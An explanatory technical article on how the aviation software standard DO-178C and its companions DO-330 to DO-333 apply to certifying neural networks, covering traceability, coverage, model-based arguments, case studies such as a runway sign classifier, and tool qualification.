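# The DO-178C companion documents DO-330 to DO-333 and their use for machine learning

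## DO-178C, its four companion documents, and where neural networks do not fit

DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, is the standard aviation regulators use to approve software in civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in December 2011 together with four companion documents: DO-330 on the qualification of software tools, DO-331 on model-based development, DO-332 on object-oriented technology and DO-333 on formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check software). EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, issued the same texts under its own numbers.

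DO-178C and its companion documents assume that people design software by writing down what it should do, then writing code that does it. To make a neural network, engineers instead choose its layout and collect examples, and a training algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the network's outputs match the examples well enough. Aircraft makers want to use such networks for jobs like finding a runway in a camera image or avoiding a collision, so engineers and regulators have had to ask how far the 2011 documents can be applied to them.

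### How DO-178C works

Airworthiness regulations require equipment to perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating conditions. Regulators recognise DO-178C as one way for an applicant, the company seeking approval, to show this for software. DO-178C is not law, so an applicant may propose another way, but *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) points out that this is risky because the applicant can't be certain the regulator will accept it.

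The work starts with a safety assessment of the whole system. Engineers assign the software a level based on what would happen if it failed. The level determines how many objectives the applicant must meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statement, decision, MC/DC |
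| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statement, decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

An objective is a numbered goal, for example that the executable code complies with the high-level requirements. Of the 71 objectives, 43 concern verification, according to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022). The applicant explains in a plan how it will meet each objective that applies, and later submits reviews, analyses and test results as evidence. When the regulator accepts that the evidence satisfies an objective, the applicant receives certification credit for that objective.

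Most of the objectives depend on a chain of documents that runs from the system requirements to the code. For example, a system requirement might state that an aircraft must warn its crew when fuel runs low. From it, engineers develop a high-level requirement that the software shall raise the warning within two seconds of the measured quantity falling below 800 kg. A low-level requirement, detailed enough to code from, might be to sample the quantity every half second and set the warning flag after three consecutive samples below 800 kg. The programmer then writes a counter and a comparison. Testers write their tests from the requirements rather than from the code, and include abnormal inputs such as a sensor that drops out.

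Traceability means that anyone can follow these links in both directions. The 3 in the code traces to "three consecutive samples", which traces to the two-second limit, which traces to the crew's need for a warning. Code that traces to no requirement is suspect. Structural coverage gives engineers a second way to find such code. They run the requirements-based tests and measure which parts of the code never ran. Each of those parts points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody intended. The simplest measure, statement coverage, counts the statements that ran. Decision coverage also requires every branch to go both ways, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

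According to *AFE 87* (2020), the report of a machine-learning project at the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), an industry research consortium, this combination of requirements-based testing and a transparent design supports the claims that the software does what its designers intended and that it does nothing else. Neural networks put both claims in doubt, especially the second.

### The companion documents

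A joint committee, RTCA's SC-205 and EUROCAE's WG-71, wrote DO-178C and its four companion documents, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software records in *Missing references in DO-333/ED-216 Annex FM.A Table FM.A-10* (2022). Their European numbers are ED-12C for DO-178C, ED-215 for DO-330, ED-218 for DO-331, ED-217 for DO-332 and ED-216 for DO-333.

DO-330 is a standalone document with its own objectives and life cycle, and developers of ground systems or electronic hardware can use it too. Engineers need it when a tool replaces or automates a step of DO-178C and nobody checks the tool's output afterward. They use the criteria in DO-178C to determine the tool qualification level, then follow DO-330 for the work required at that level.

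The other three documents, DO-331 to DO-333, are supplements applied on top of DO-178C. Each uses DO-178C's section numbers with a prefix (MB, OO or FM) and adds to its objectives, changes them or leaves them as they were. The forum's paper corrects a small error in DO-333. The supplement lists a table of objectives for dealing with the regulator as unchanged from DO-178C, but two of those objectives call for the certification plan, and section FM.11.1 changes what that plan must contain. The forum advises applicants to follow FM.11.1.

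DO-331 covers projects in which a model, often a block diagram, expresses requirements or design. It adds objectives for the model itself and, if an applicant wants credit for simulating the model instead of reviewing it, for the simulation. DO-333 lets an applicant use formal proof in place of some reviews and tests, provided, among other things, that the analysis is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it is false.

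### DO-332 and object-oriented software

DO-332, which covers object-oriented programming, has the least to do with machine learning, though it may well apply to other software on an aircraft that carries a neural network. In object-oriented languages such as C++ and Java, programmers group data and the operations on them into classes. A subclass inherits from a parent class and may replace some of the parent's operations. A program can use an object of the subclass wherever it can use one of the parent class, so which version of an operation runs may depend on what happens in flight.

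DO-332 includes an objective called local type consistency, which is based on the computer scientist Barbara Liskov's substitution principle: a subclass may not require more of its callers than its parent class did, or guarantee them less. Suppose a class for altitude sensors has a read operation that always returns a height between 0 and 50,000 feet, and a new subclass for a radar altimeter returns −1 when it has no signal. Calling code that was tested with the old sensors now treats −1 as a height. Following Liskov's principle is the accepted way to prevent such errors. The consistency is "local" because the applicant only has to show it for substitutions that can occur in the actual program. The applicant can do this in one of three ways: prove it formally, run the parent's tests on every subclass that can take its place, or test every operation that could run at each point of call.

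Another objective requires the applicant to show that dynamic memory management is robust against several kinds of failure. Object-oriented programs tend to create and discard objects as they run, and over hours this can exhaust the memory or break it into pieces too small to use. A program can also release an object that another part still uses, or take unpredictably long to find space. DO-332 also has guidance on overloaded names, type conversion, exceptions, generic code and virtualisation, where one program interprets another.

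These requirements are relevant to inference software, the code that runs a trained network on the aircraft. A C++ library might have a parent class for layers, a subclass for each kind of layer, and a loop that passes data through the layers in sequence. Under DO-332, the applicant would have to show that every kind of layer satisfies the parent class's contract and that the buffers between layers cannot run out of memory. This evidence would be identical whether the library was loaded with carefully trained weights or random weights of the same size. DO-332 contains nothing about learned weights, and if the programmers write the inference code in plain C with fixed buffers, the applicant may not need the supplement.

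Dmitriev and colleagues consider how DO-331, the hardware standard DO-254 and the system-level standard ARP4754A apply to a neural network, but leave out DO-332. Luettig and colleagues list DO-332 among the supplements but don't use it in their analysis of learned software.

### Where a neural network does not fit

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) traces the difficulty to the fact that learned algorithms get their behavior from data, rather than from instructions as conventional algorithms do. The inference software still consists of instructions, mostly multiplications and additions, and DO-178C suits it well. But the same few pages of code can run a runway detector or a network with an entirely different function, depending on the weights.

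The first problem is traceability, because no one can give a reason for a single weight in a runway detector as they can for the 3 in the fuel warning. Engineers can extract all the weights and connections, as AVSI observes, but the list does not describe the intended behaviour, so no one can trace it back to the requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that an applicant cannot achieve the traceability objectives for such a model. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace calls those objectives irrelevant, because neurons, weights and individual lines of code do not represent design choices that belong to a particular requirement.

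One possible repair is to trace requirements through the data. Luettig and colleagues describe a chain in which high-level requirements lead to requirements on data and performance, and the data set serves as the layer of low-level requirements. They concede that a gap remains between the requirements and what the network does. AVSI's engineers had already rejected the idea that a training set can serve as a specification, because the set may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the aircraft will meet. They also note that for some functions, such as recognising a pedestrian, it is hard to see what a full specification would look like. AVSI's position is stronger, because a trace to a data set usefully documents where a network's behaviour came from but does not establish what the network will do with an image unlike any in the set.

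Structural coverage fails in the opposite way: it becomes too easy. Take a layer of two neurons with two inputs. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds them up with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum on if it is positive and zero if it is not. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A programmer would write the layer as a loop:

```
for i in 0..1:
    s = b[i]
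    for j in 0..1:
        s = s + W[i][j] * x[j]
    if s > 0:
        y[i] = s
    else:
        y[i] = 0
```

Suppose the biases are zero and the weights make the first neuron compute max(0, x₀ − x₁) and the second max(0, x₁ − x₀). With the input (2, 1), the first neuron's sum is 1, so the program takes the upper branch. The second neuron's sum is −1, so the program takes the lower one. Both loops run and finish. This one test therefore executes every statement and produces both outcomes of every decision. Because each decision contains only one condition, MC/DC requires no further tests. Coverage is 100%, and the output, (1, 0), is correct.

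Suppose training went slightly wrong and the second neuron computes max(0, 1.5x₁ − x₀). The same test now gives a sum of −0.5, but the output is still (1, 0) and coverage is still 100%. For the input (1, 2), however, the second neuron returns 2 instead of 1. Coverage misses this error because it is in the value of a weight, whereas unwanted behaviour in conventional code often has its own branch, which shows up as code that no test has run.

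Writing out each neuron as separate code would not help much. The example would then need a second test, but branch coverage only requires each neuron to be on once and off once, while a network of n such neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. The problem also occurs beyond toy examples. Dmitriev and colleagues cite the work on DeepXplore, a system for testing neural networks, in which one randomly picked input covered all of the code. An applicant can therefore meet the coverage objectives and learn almost nothing from doing so. Researchers have tried measuring coverage by neurons instead of lines of code, but according to Luettig and colleagues, this has proved ineffective for judging how much behaviour the tests exercise.

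In DO-178C, a parameter data item is a file of values, such as a configuration table, that changes what the software does without changing the executable code. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating a neural network's weights as a parameter data item but rejected the idea because the applicant would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is practical for a small table but, in their judgement, impossible for a large network.

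Much DO-178C evidence comes from a competent person reviewing something and finding it correct. Reviewers check that the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent with one another and faithful to the requirements above them. If the network itself replaces the low-level requirements, as one reading of DO-331 allows, reviewers have only an array of numbers to check. Dmitriev and colleagues judge that traditional review cannot establish that such an array is accurate or consistent. Nobody can show that the tests cover every low-level requirement either, because nobody can tell where in the network one requirement ends and the next begins. Reviewers could check the data instead, but AVSI points out that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a network give a wrong output, so a reviewer may not recognize a problematic example.

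### What the industry's own reviews concluded

AVSI's project brought together Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Embraer, GE Aviation, Honeywell, Saab and Thales with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA. Its members reviewed more than 150 papers and found little research on safety assurance. Early in their report, they call certification of safety-critical systems with embedded learned components "unattainable using existing certification tools and processes", but later they call the current guidance "necessary but insufficient". The later wording is more useful because it separates what still works from what is missing. The code and hardware that implement a network should meet the existing standards like any other, but there must also be some way to justify confidence in the learned behaviour. Ordinary verification is enough where machine learning only helps designers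 to tune something like the fixed settings of a conventional flight controller.

The project also found that the problem extends beyond the software to the system's safety assessment. Safety assessments assign no failure rate to software. They rely on the rigour required by the software level to keep design errors out. A manufacturer can therefore run identical software on several computers and count this as protection against hardware faults. The copies are less valuable if confidence in the software drops. AVSI's engineers therefore looked at architectures in which a conventional monitor, developed under DO-178C, watches the network and switches to a simpler backup when something goes wrong. They thought this could maintain safety if the monitor can catch bad behaviour in time. However, many of the functions for which the industry most wants networks have no conventional equivalent to use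 as a backup.

A year later the committee writing a new standard, SAE International's G-34 with EUROCAE's WG-114, published its own survey. SAE International published it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021, AIR6988) on 30 April, and EUROCAE as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021, ER-022) in May. The committee reviewed the standards for airborne and ground software, hardware and systems to establish "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used" for artificial intelligence, and listed concerns for a future standard to address. It thus assumed at the outset, as well as concluded, that the existing standards could not be relied on. Dmitriev and colleagues fairly object that the survey identifies gaps and possible approaches but does not cover particular objectives in detail, which an applicant would need.

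In mid-2025 EUROCAE still listed the new standard, ED-324, as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2025. Dmitriev and colleagues had expected to wait years for it, so they looked for a way to work within the existing documents. They found one at Level D, which has no objectives for low-level requirements, source code or structural coverage and mainly requires black-box testing against high-level requirements. Cofer also sees low-criticality software as a place to begin, but notes that the evidence at that level does not address unintended function.

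## Treating a trained network as a design model under DO-331

Dmitriev and colleagues used DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, to fit a trained network into the DO-178C process at Level D. Aerospace engineers often design a controller as a diagram of connected blocks, which they can run on a desktop computer long before any flight code exists. Under DO-331, such a diagram can replace written requirements, and the kind of model determines which ones.

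A specification model expresses high-level requirements, so it describes what the software must do but not how. For the fuel warning described earlier, it might be a chart with two states, warning on and warning off, and the conditions for moving between them. A design model expresses low-level requirements or software architecture, which for this warning would mean the half-second sampling, the counter and the comparison with 800 kg. Any model from which engineers produce source code counts as a design model. A model can't be both kinds, so a design model must always have a separate set of requirements above it for engineers to check it against.

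DO-331 also lets an applicant use simulation as verification evidence. Engineers feed the model a series of inputs, such as a fuel quantity that falls slowly past 800 kg, and compare the outputs with the high-level requirements. This can replace reviewing the model by eye when the applicant needs to show, for example, that the low-level requirements are accurate and comply with the high-level ones. The applicant must also show that the simulation cases and procedures are correct, check the results, and explain any discrepancies. A desktop simulation cannot show that the code works on the aircraft's computer, so the applicant still has to test the code.

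### Handing a trained network to the software team

DO-331 gives several examples of how systems and software engineers can divide the work. In MB Example 5, the systems engineers write the requirements and build the design model, and the software team turns the model into code. Dmitriev and colleagues propose the same division for a neural network. Systems engineers write requirements in ordinary text, train the network and freeze its weights. The software team then receives the trained model as its low-level requirements and writes the inference software from it. The proposal excludes networks that keep learning in service.

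A trained model can play this role because it specifies the computation precisely, in simple arithmetic. In the two-neuron example, the second output is x₁ − x₀ if that is positive and zero otherwise. The programmer may need some extra text, for instance to specify a library for matrix operations, but does not have to guess. If training had gone wrong and produced 1.5x₁ − x₀, the programmer would implement that just as faithfully, and every comparison between model and code would succeed. The code is therefore easy to verify against the model, while the systems engineers have to judge whether the model itself is any good.

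At Level D, DO-178C requires very little on that question. The textual requirements from which the engineers developed the model count as both system and high-level requirements, so the objective that the two agree is met automatically. Reviewers can check the text in the usual way. Testers can run the finished code with normal and abnormal inputs and confirm that they have a test for every requirement. The objectives that require examining the low-level requirements begin at Level C. Dmitriev and colleagues correctly conclude that an applicant can meet every Level D objective, but this is because Level D treats the design of any software as a black box.

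The argument also depends on how the applicant classifies the weights. If they were a parameter data item, the option that Dmitriev and colleagues rejected, the objective to verify all the behaviour they produce would apply even at Level D, and meeting it would be impossible. The same weights need no separate verification if they are classified as low-level requirements. An applicant who follows the proposal would presumably have to compile the weights into the program, since a file that someone can replace without changing the code looks very much like a parameter data item.

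Some of the objectives that Level C adds concern the low-level requirements directly. Running the network on test data can help with several of them, as simulating a block diagram can, provided the applicant also shows that the test data are correct and complete. But test runs do not solve the problems of traceability and coverage. The applicant must also identify derived requirements, which do not trace to anything above them, and report them to the safety engineers. In a block diagram, a derived requirement might be a filter that the designer added to smooth a noisy signal, but nobody can pick out the equivalent in a network.

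### The runway sign classifier

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried the argument on a working system, a network they built to find airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. They considered three uses for it and began with the first, an aid that reads signs out to a pilot who can also see them, which would be Level D. A monitor that warns the crew and then brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign would be Level C, and a system that helps to steer an autonomous aircraft would be Level A or B.

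The network, a compact object detector called YOLOv2, takes an image of 128 by 128 pixels, draws a box around each airport sign and classifies it as mandatory (red) or informational (yellow). The requirements were a precision above 95% and an answer within 100 milliseconds. The team found no public data set of airport signs, so they generated about 1,000 images of four airports in the FlightGear flight simulator, kept 500 and set aside 30% of those for testing. They also labelled about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube.

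At first the network did worse on the test images than on the validation images. The team found that some conditions had too few training examples and that some labelled boxes were misplaced. They corrected the data and repeated the training and testing until the network passed. Its precision exceeded 99% on the synthetic and real test images combined.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. The team used "precision" to mean the share of actual signs that the network found, which is usually called recall and does not count false alarms, although a separate robustness test did include some images without signs. The team also made several rounds of corrections in response to test failures, which makes the synthetic test images a weaker check than fresh ones would be. There were also only 50 real images, and a network that failed on one real image in twenty would still get all 50 right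 about 8% of the time.

Dmitriev and colleagues found no obstacle to meeting any of the eleven Level D objectives for development and verification. They tested only on a PC and left out the camera and the aircraft computer, because that work is the same as for ordinary software. They counted the training images as part of the high-level requirements and had colleagues review them. They sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements that the images tested.

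In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues built the Level C version by keeping the first network and adding a second of a different design, a Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that might contain a sign and then classifies them. A different person built the second network, in Python instead of MATLAB, and trained it on images from another simulator, X-Plane. Both networks process every camera image. A safety monitor forwards the first network's output only if the two agree on the class of the sign and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output invalid. The team argues that each network then needs only Level D assurance, even though the system is Level C.

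The monitor measures overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The team set the threshold at 0.32, which two boxes of equal size reach when they share just under half of each box. They chose this value to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, rather than to keep wrong answers below a given rate. They report a mean overlap of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.54, but a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation that large, so these figures don't help in judging the threshold.

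The team also tagged images with the data requirements they satisfied, such as airport, weather, time of day and distance, so that reviewers could see where examples were scarce. The tags do not reveal gaps in the data requirements themselves. Those requirements cover signs 10 to 16 metres away, while the system requirements carried over from the Level D version call for recognising signs up to 75 metres away.

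Dmitriev and colleagues then analysed 23 objectives that Level C adds and that machine learning might affect:

| Objectives at Level C | Number | What the project did |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, reviewing and testing the requirements and the models | 14 | Met them directly |
| Testing the executable code against low-level requirements, and checking those tests | 4 | Tested the trained models instead of the code |
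| Derived low-level requirements, traceability, test coverage of low-level requirements, statement coverage | 4 | Relied on the two networks and the monitor |
| Data coupling and control coupling (how parts of the code affect one another) | 1 | Left this to conventional methods |

Their summary counts five objectives as justified by the architecture, but the detailed analysis names only the four in the table.

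Redundancy does not supply the missing evidence for those four. Two networks' weights are no easier to trace than one's, so a regulator would have to accept the architecture as a substitute for that evidence. It may be a reasonable substitute, since it stops many errors from reaching the output and even a perfect traceability document would stop none. But it only works when the networks make different mistakes. Both learned from simulated images, so an unusual sign or a patch of glare that neither simulator depicts could mislead both. The argument depends on how often the networks agree on a wrong answer, which the project does not report, although it does report how closely their boxes agree.

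### Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level

Collins Aerospace has taken a neural network through the FAA's procedures by staying at Level D. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests altitudes to the pilot, using a small network in place of a calculation that needs much more computing power. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the function was not a new capability and that the aim was to test the certification path. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), the process took more than a year of work with the FAA.

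Collins submitted a white paper, which Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. It explained the network's design, intended use and operating conditions. It also described the training data, how Collins had collected and prepared them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings, and it gave test results to show that the trained model met its requirements. The FAA and Collins agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The FAA uses issue papers to settle how an applicant will deal with something novel. This one applies to several technical standard orders, which are FAA minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

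The agreement shows that the FAA will accept evidence about data, operating conditions and test performance for a Level D network. It is not evidence that the FAA accepts the design-model argument, because Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention DO-331 or any other supplement in connection with it. They also do not report that the FAA has authorised equipment containing the function. At Level D it hardly matters whether the applicant calls the network a design model, because no objective requires verification of the low-level requirements. The FAA did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network was only one component of a larger piece of software, so a Level C applicant who wants to develop each of two networks to Level D should probably expect some resistance.

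### A separate layer for learning

In the design-model argument, training happens at system level, where the standard ARP4754A sets only general goals that would apply to any technology. The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983, which EUROCAE and SAE International are developing jointly, would add detailed objectives at that level. It introduces the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, and which the applicant assures as a single unit. The applicant would write requirements for the constituent, manage the data, design and train the model, and verify the result. DO-178C and its supplements would then apply to the software as before. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide deck for an FAA meeting, presents this as a way to fill a gap without changing the existing standards.

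This is much the same split that Dmitriev and colleagues made with MB Example 5, except that the applicant has to justify the learning as well as the code. Engineers would also have to show that the model keeps its performance when they convert it for the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers can't show this by examining software or hardware items one at a time, so they have to check the integrated system or software.

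The first issue covers only supervised learning that finishes before installation, and only up to Level C, which excludes Levels A and B. A first ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The page also listed a June 2027 target for the reports with supporting information and worked use cases.

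The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed much of the same approach in its own guidance, under the name learning assurance. This means planned evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and also performs adequately on new and slightly altered inputs. Applicants have to define and check the quality of their data, measure performance on independent data, and give quantified bounds on how well the model generalises. They must also show that converting the model for the aircraft does not degrade it. EASA will at first accept only supervised learning, and no learned components at Level A or B. (It also sorts AI applications into its own Levels 1 to 3, but those describe how much the human does and have nothing to do with software levels.)

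Dmitriev and colleagues compared the Level C objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance and found no counterpart to the four objectives for which they had relied on redundancy. EASA has therefore not found a way to trace weights or measure coverage of a network's behaviour, and instead asks for evidence about data and generalisation. That seems sensible, though a bound on average error on new inputs does not ensure that the software contains no unintended function.

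The guidance is not yet law. EASA described Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, as a usable first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance. Binding rules are to come from rulemaking task RMT.0742, which responds to the EU's AI Act. EASA published its first proposal under this task, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, applying the general framework to individual areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September 2026, six months after the comment period ended, EASA had issued neither its responses nor the second proposal. EASA had also hoped to support its rules with ED-324, which has been delayed.

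### The FAA's objection and the Overarching Properties

The FAA takes a more gradual approach. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it favours existing methods wherever they are adequate, starts with low-criticality functions, and distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. It prefers to settle new questions on actual projects, such as the cruise-level function, before writing general guidance.

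Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a specific concern about ED-324: the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers produce a model and too little on the deployed model itself. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for, and present evidence on, six characteristics:

- the precision of the model's outputs
- its behaviour inside and outside its intended operating conditions
- its expected error
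- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- the completeness of the data across the range of valid inputs

The objection is fair. Following a good process is more convincing for conventional software because reviewers can inspect what each step produced, which they can't do with a set of weights. A well-documented training process can still produce a poor network. But the committee calls the draft performance-based in its slides, so the disagreement may be partly about emphasis. As the FAA concedes in its last item, measuring a deployed model also requires test data that represent real operations, and an applicant can only defend those data by explaining how it collected and selected them.

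Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE take a different approach, which might eventually reach Level A, in their FAA-sponsored report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026). They argue from the Overarching Properties, three general properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approval. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what the stakeholders want. Correctness means that the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact. An applicant argues for each property from a set of premises and must support every premise with evidence. The conventional parts of the system can still go through DO-178C.

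The hypothetical system keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and a flight management system combines the estimates. The example network is tiny, with input images of 8 by 16 pixels. Its developers trained it on about 179,000 simulated images from four lighting and weather conditions, but its squared error at night was at least four times as high as in any daytime condition.

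Innocuity is the hardest property to argue for, because nobody can point to the part of a network that the requirements do not call for. Paul and colleagues therefore list the ways the network could contribute to a hazard and require a safeguard against each, either in the network component or downstream. In one safeguard, the flight management system announces a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This would not catch an error that the networks share, a weakness the runway sign classifier also has, and the safeguard does not require the networks to differ.

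The argument for innocuity depends on a complete list of failure conditions, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove. They offer the premises as a template, without the evidence that a real Level A system would need, and the report states that it is not FAA policy. They leave several questions open, including how to estimate a network's probability of failure and how to test whether a data set represents complex operating conditions.

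## Qualifying data-processing and training tools under DO-330

A company building a neural network uses one program to label images, another to adjust the weights, and others to turn the trained model into code and score it on test data. Some engineers hope that qualifying these tools under DO-330 can supply some of the missing evidence about the weights.

### When a tool needs qualification

An applicant must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. Projects don't normally qualify a compiler, even though it produces the code that runs on the aircraft, because they test the compiled program. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a tool also needs no qualification if the applicant does not use it to show compliance with an objective.

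DO-178C has three criteria for the remaining tools:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could introduce an error. The usual example is a generator that turns block diagrams into source code.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing some other verification or development work.
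- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the applicant claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or 3, depending on what the applicant uses it to justify. For example, a proof tool might show that no variable in a program can overflow. Criterion 3 applies if the applicant uses the proof only to replace a manual search for overflows, but criterion 2 applies if the applicant also skips some robustness tests because of it.

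The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level, as the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) sets out:

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

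The effort needed to qualify a tool depends on its qualification level. A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14, and the forum notes that most tools are TQL-5. In *DO-330/ED-215* (2013), Frédéric Pothon of ACG Solutions compares the effort of qualifying a code generator to that of developing the airborne software itself.

DO-330 divides the evidence between the tool's user and its developer. The user explains in the certification plan why the tool needs qualification and what credit the user seeks for it. The user also writes the tool operational requirements, which state what the tool must do for the project, and installs the tool where engineers will use it. Someone must then verify that the tool meets those requirements. The user must validate the tool by showing that the requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, and that the running tool meets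 the project's needs. The user must also analyse the tool's known problems.

The developer supplies plans, detailed tool requirements, design, code and test results. This evidence first becomes necessary at TQL-4, where the requirements must describe every function of the tool, including those the user doesn't need. At TQL-5 the user can treat the tool as a black box and qualify it without any help from the developer. (DO-330 is inconsistent about the paperwork here. As the Forum for Aeronautical Software points out, one paragraph requires a separate tool accomplishment summary only for TQL-1 to TQL-4, but a table lists it for TQL-5 too.)

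Developers of commercial tools can write operational requirements for a typical user, and each actual user then adds to them. Developers can also sell a qualification kit, which may contain requirements, test reports, user instructions and a list of error messages, according to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021). The user remains fully responsible, and the qualification is valid for only one system.

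### Four tools for one Level C network

Suppose a company develops a network for the Level C function described earlier, which warns the crew and brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign. If nobody checks the output of the company's tools, the criteria give these results:

| Tool | Possible error | Criterion | TQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generator | The C code differs from the trained model | 1 | TQL-3 |
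| Test-scoring tool | A poor network gets a passing score | 3 | TQL-5 |
| Training framework | The weights are wrong | 1, if the criteria apply | TQL-3 |
| Data-labelling tool | Labels are wrong in training, testing or both | 1 or 3 | TQL-3 or TQL-5 |

The code generator is the clearest case, because its output runs on the aircraft. According to Pothon, an applicant with a qualified generator can claim credit for most of the objectives for reviewing source code, including compliance with the low-level requirements and traceability to them. The applicant still has to analyse execution time and memory use, and confirm that the generator processed every input file. Qualification can also partly replace tests of the code against the model, if the applicant verifies the generator on a representative set of inputs. For a network, that set would presumably have to include every type of layer the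 generator supports.

Like a careful programmer, however, a qualified generator would copy a badly trained weight faithfully into the code.

The company could avoid TQL-3 by checking the generated code instead. Engineers could review the few loops and use a short script to compare the arrays of weights with those in the trained model. The script would need qualification, but only at TQL-5, since it can miss an error but can't introduce one.

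Ordinary machine-learning software makes either approach difficult. According to *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, by Perotto, Pires and colleagues, the two most widely used frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, rely on additional proprietary or opaque modules to deploy a model on its target hardware. AIDGE, an open-source French platform, is meant to generate code in which each layer keeps the same identity from the model to the source. Its designers also want every step, including training, to be repeatable, with the user controlling all random seeds. In 2024 these were design aims of an early-stage project, not evidence of a qualified generator.

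The test-scoring tool compares the network's answers with the labels and calculates a score, so it can fail to detect an error in the network but cannot introduce one. If the company used a good score to justify skipping other verification, criterion 2 would apply, but at Level C the result would still be TQL-5. Even a simple scorer needs validation, as the runway sign team's mix-up of precision and recall shows. A tool that calculated recall correctly would pass verification against a requirement to calculate recall, but would give the wrong evidence for a system requirement on precision.

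*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes far more scoring of this kind, for Level D. Its method combines manual reviews with automated checks of the data and the model into a certification score from 0 to 100. An applicant who relied on the automated checks to meet objectives would have to qualify them, probably at TQL-5. The weighted total is a bigger problem, because a high mark for documentation can offset a low one for robustness, while DO-178C requires applicants to meet each objective separately.

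The training framework is harder to classify. The forum lists requirements, architecture, source code, executable code and parameter data items as outputs that can bring a tool under criterion 1. Weights are on that list whether the applicant treats them as low-level requirements or as a parameter data item, which points to TQL-3. But if systems engineers train the network before the software process begins, as in the design-model argument, the applicant might reply that training doesn't replace any process in DO-178C, or that testing the trained model verifies the framework's output. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* gives a stricter condition, under which the exemption applies when people verify the output as section 6 of DO-178C describes. At Level C that includes traceability and coverage, which tests of a network do not provide.

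The labelling tool's classification depends on how its labels are used. Labels on test images are test data, so a wrong one might hide an error, which suggests criterion 3. Labels on training images are not part of the airborne software, but they affect the model's weights. The runway sign team counted its training images as part of the high-level requirements, and on that reading the labelling tool produces requirements and falls under criterion 1. The same tool would then be TQL-3 when used on training images and TQL-5 when used on test images.

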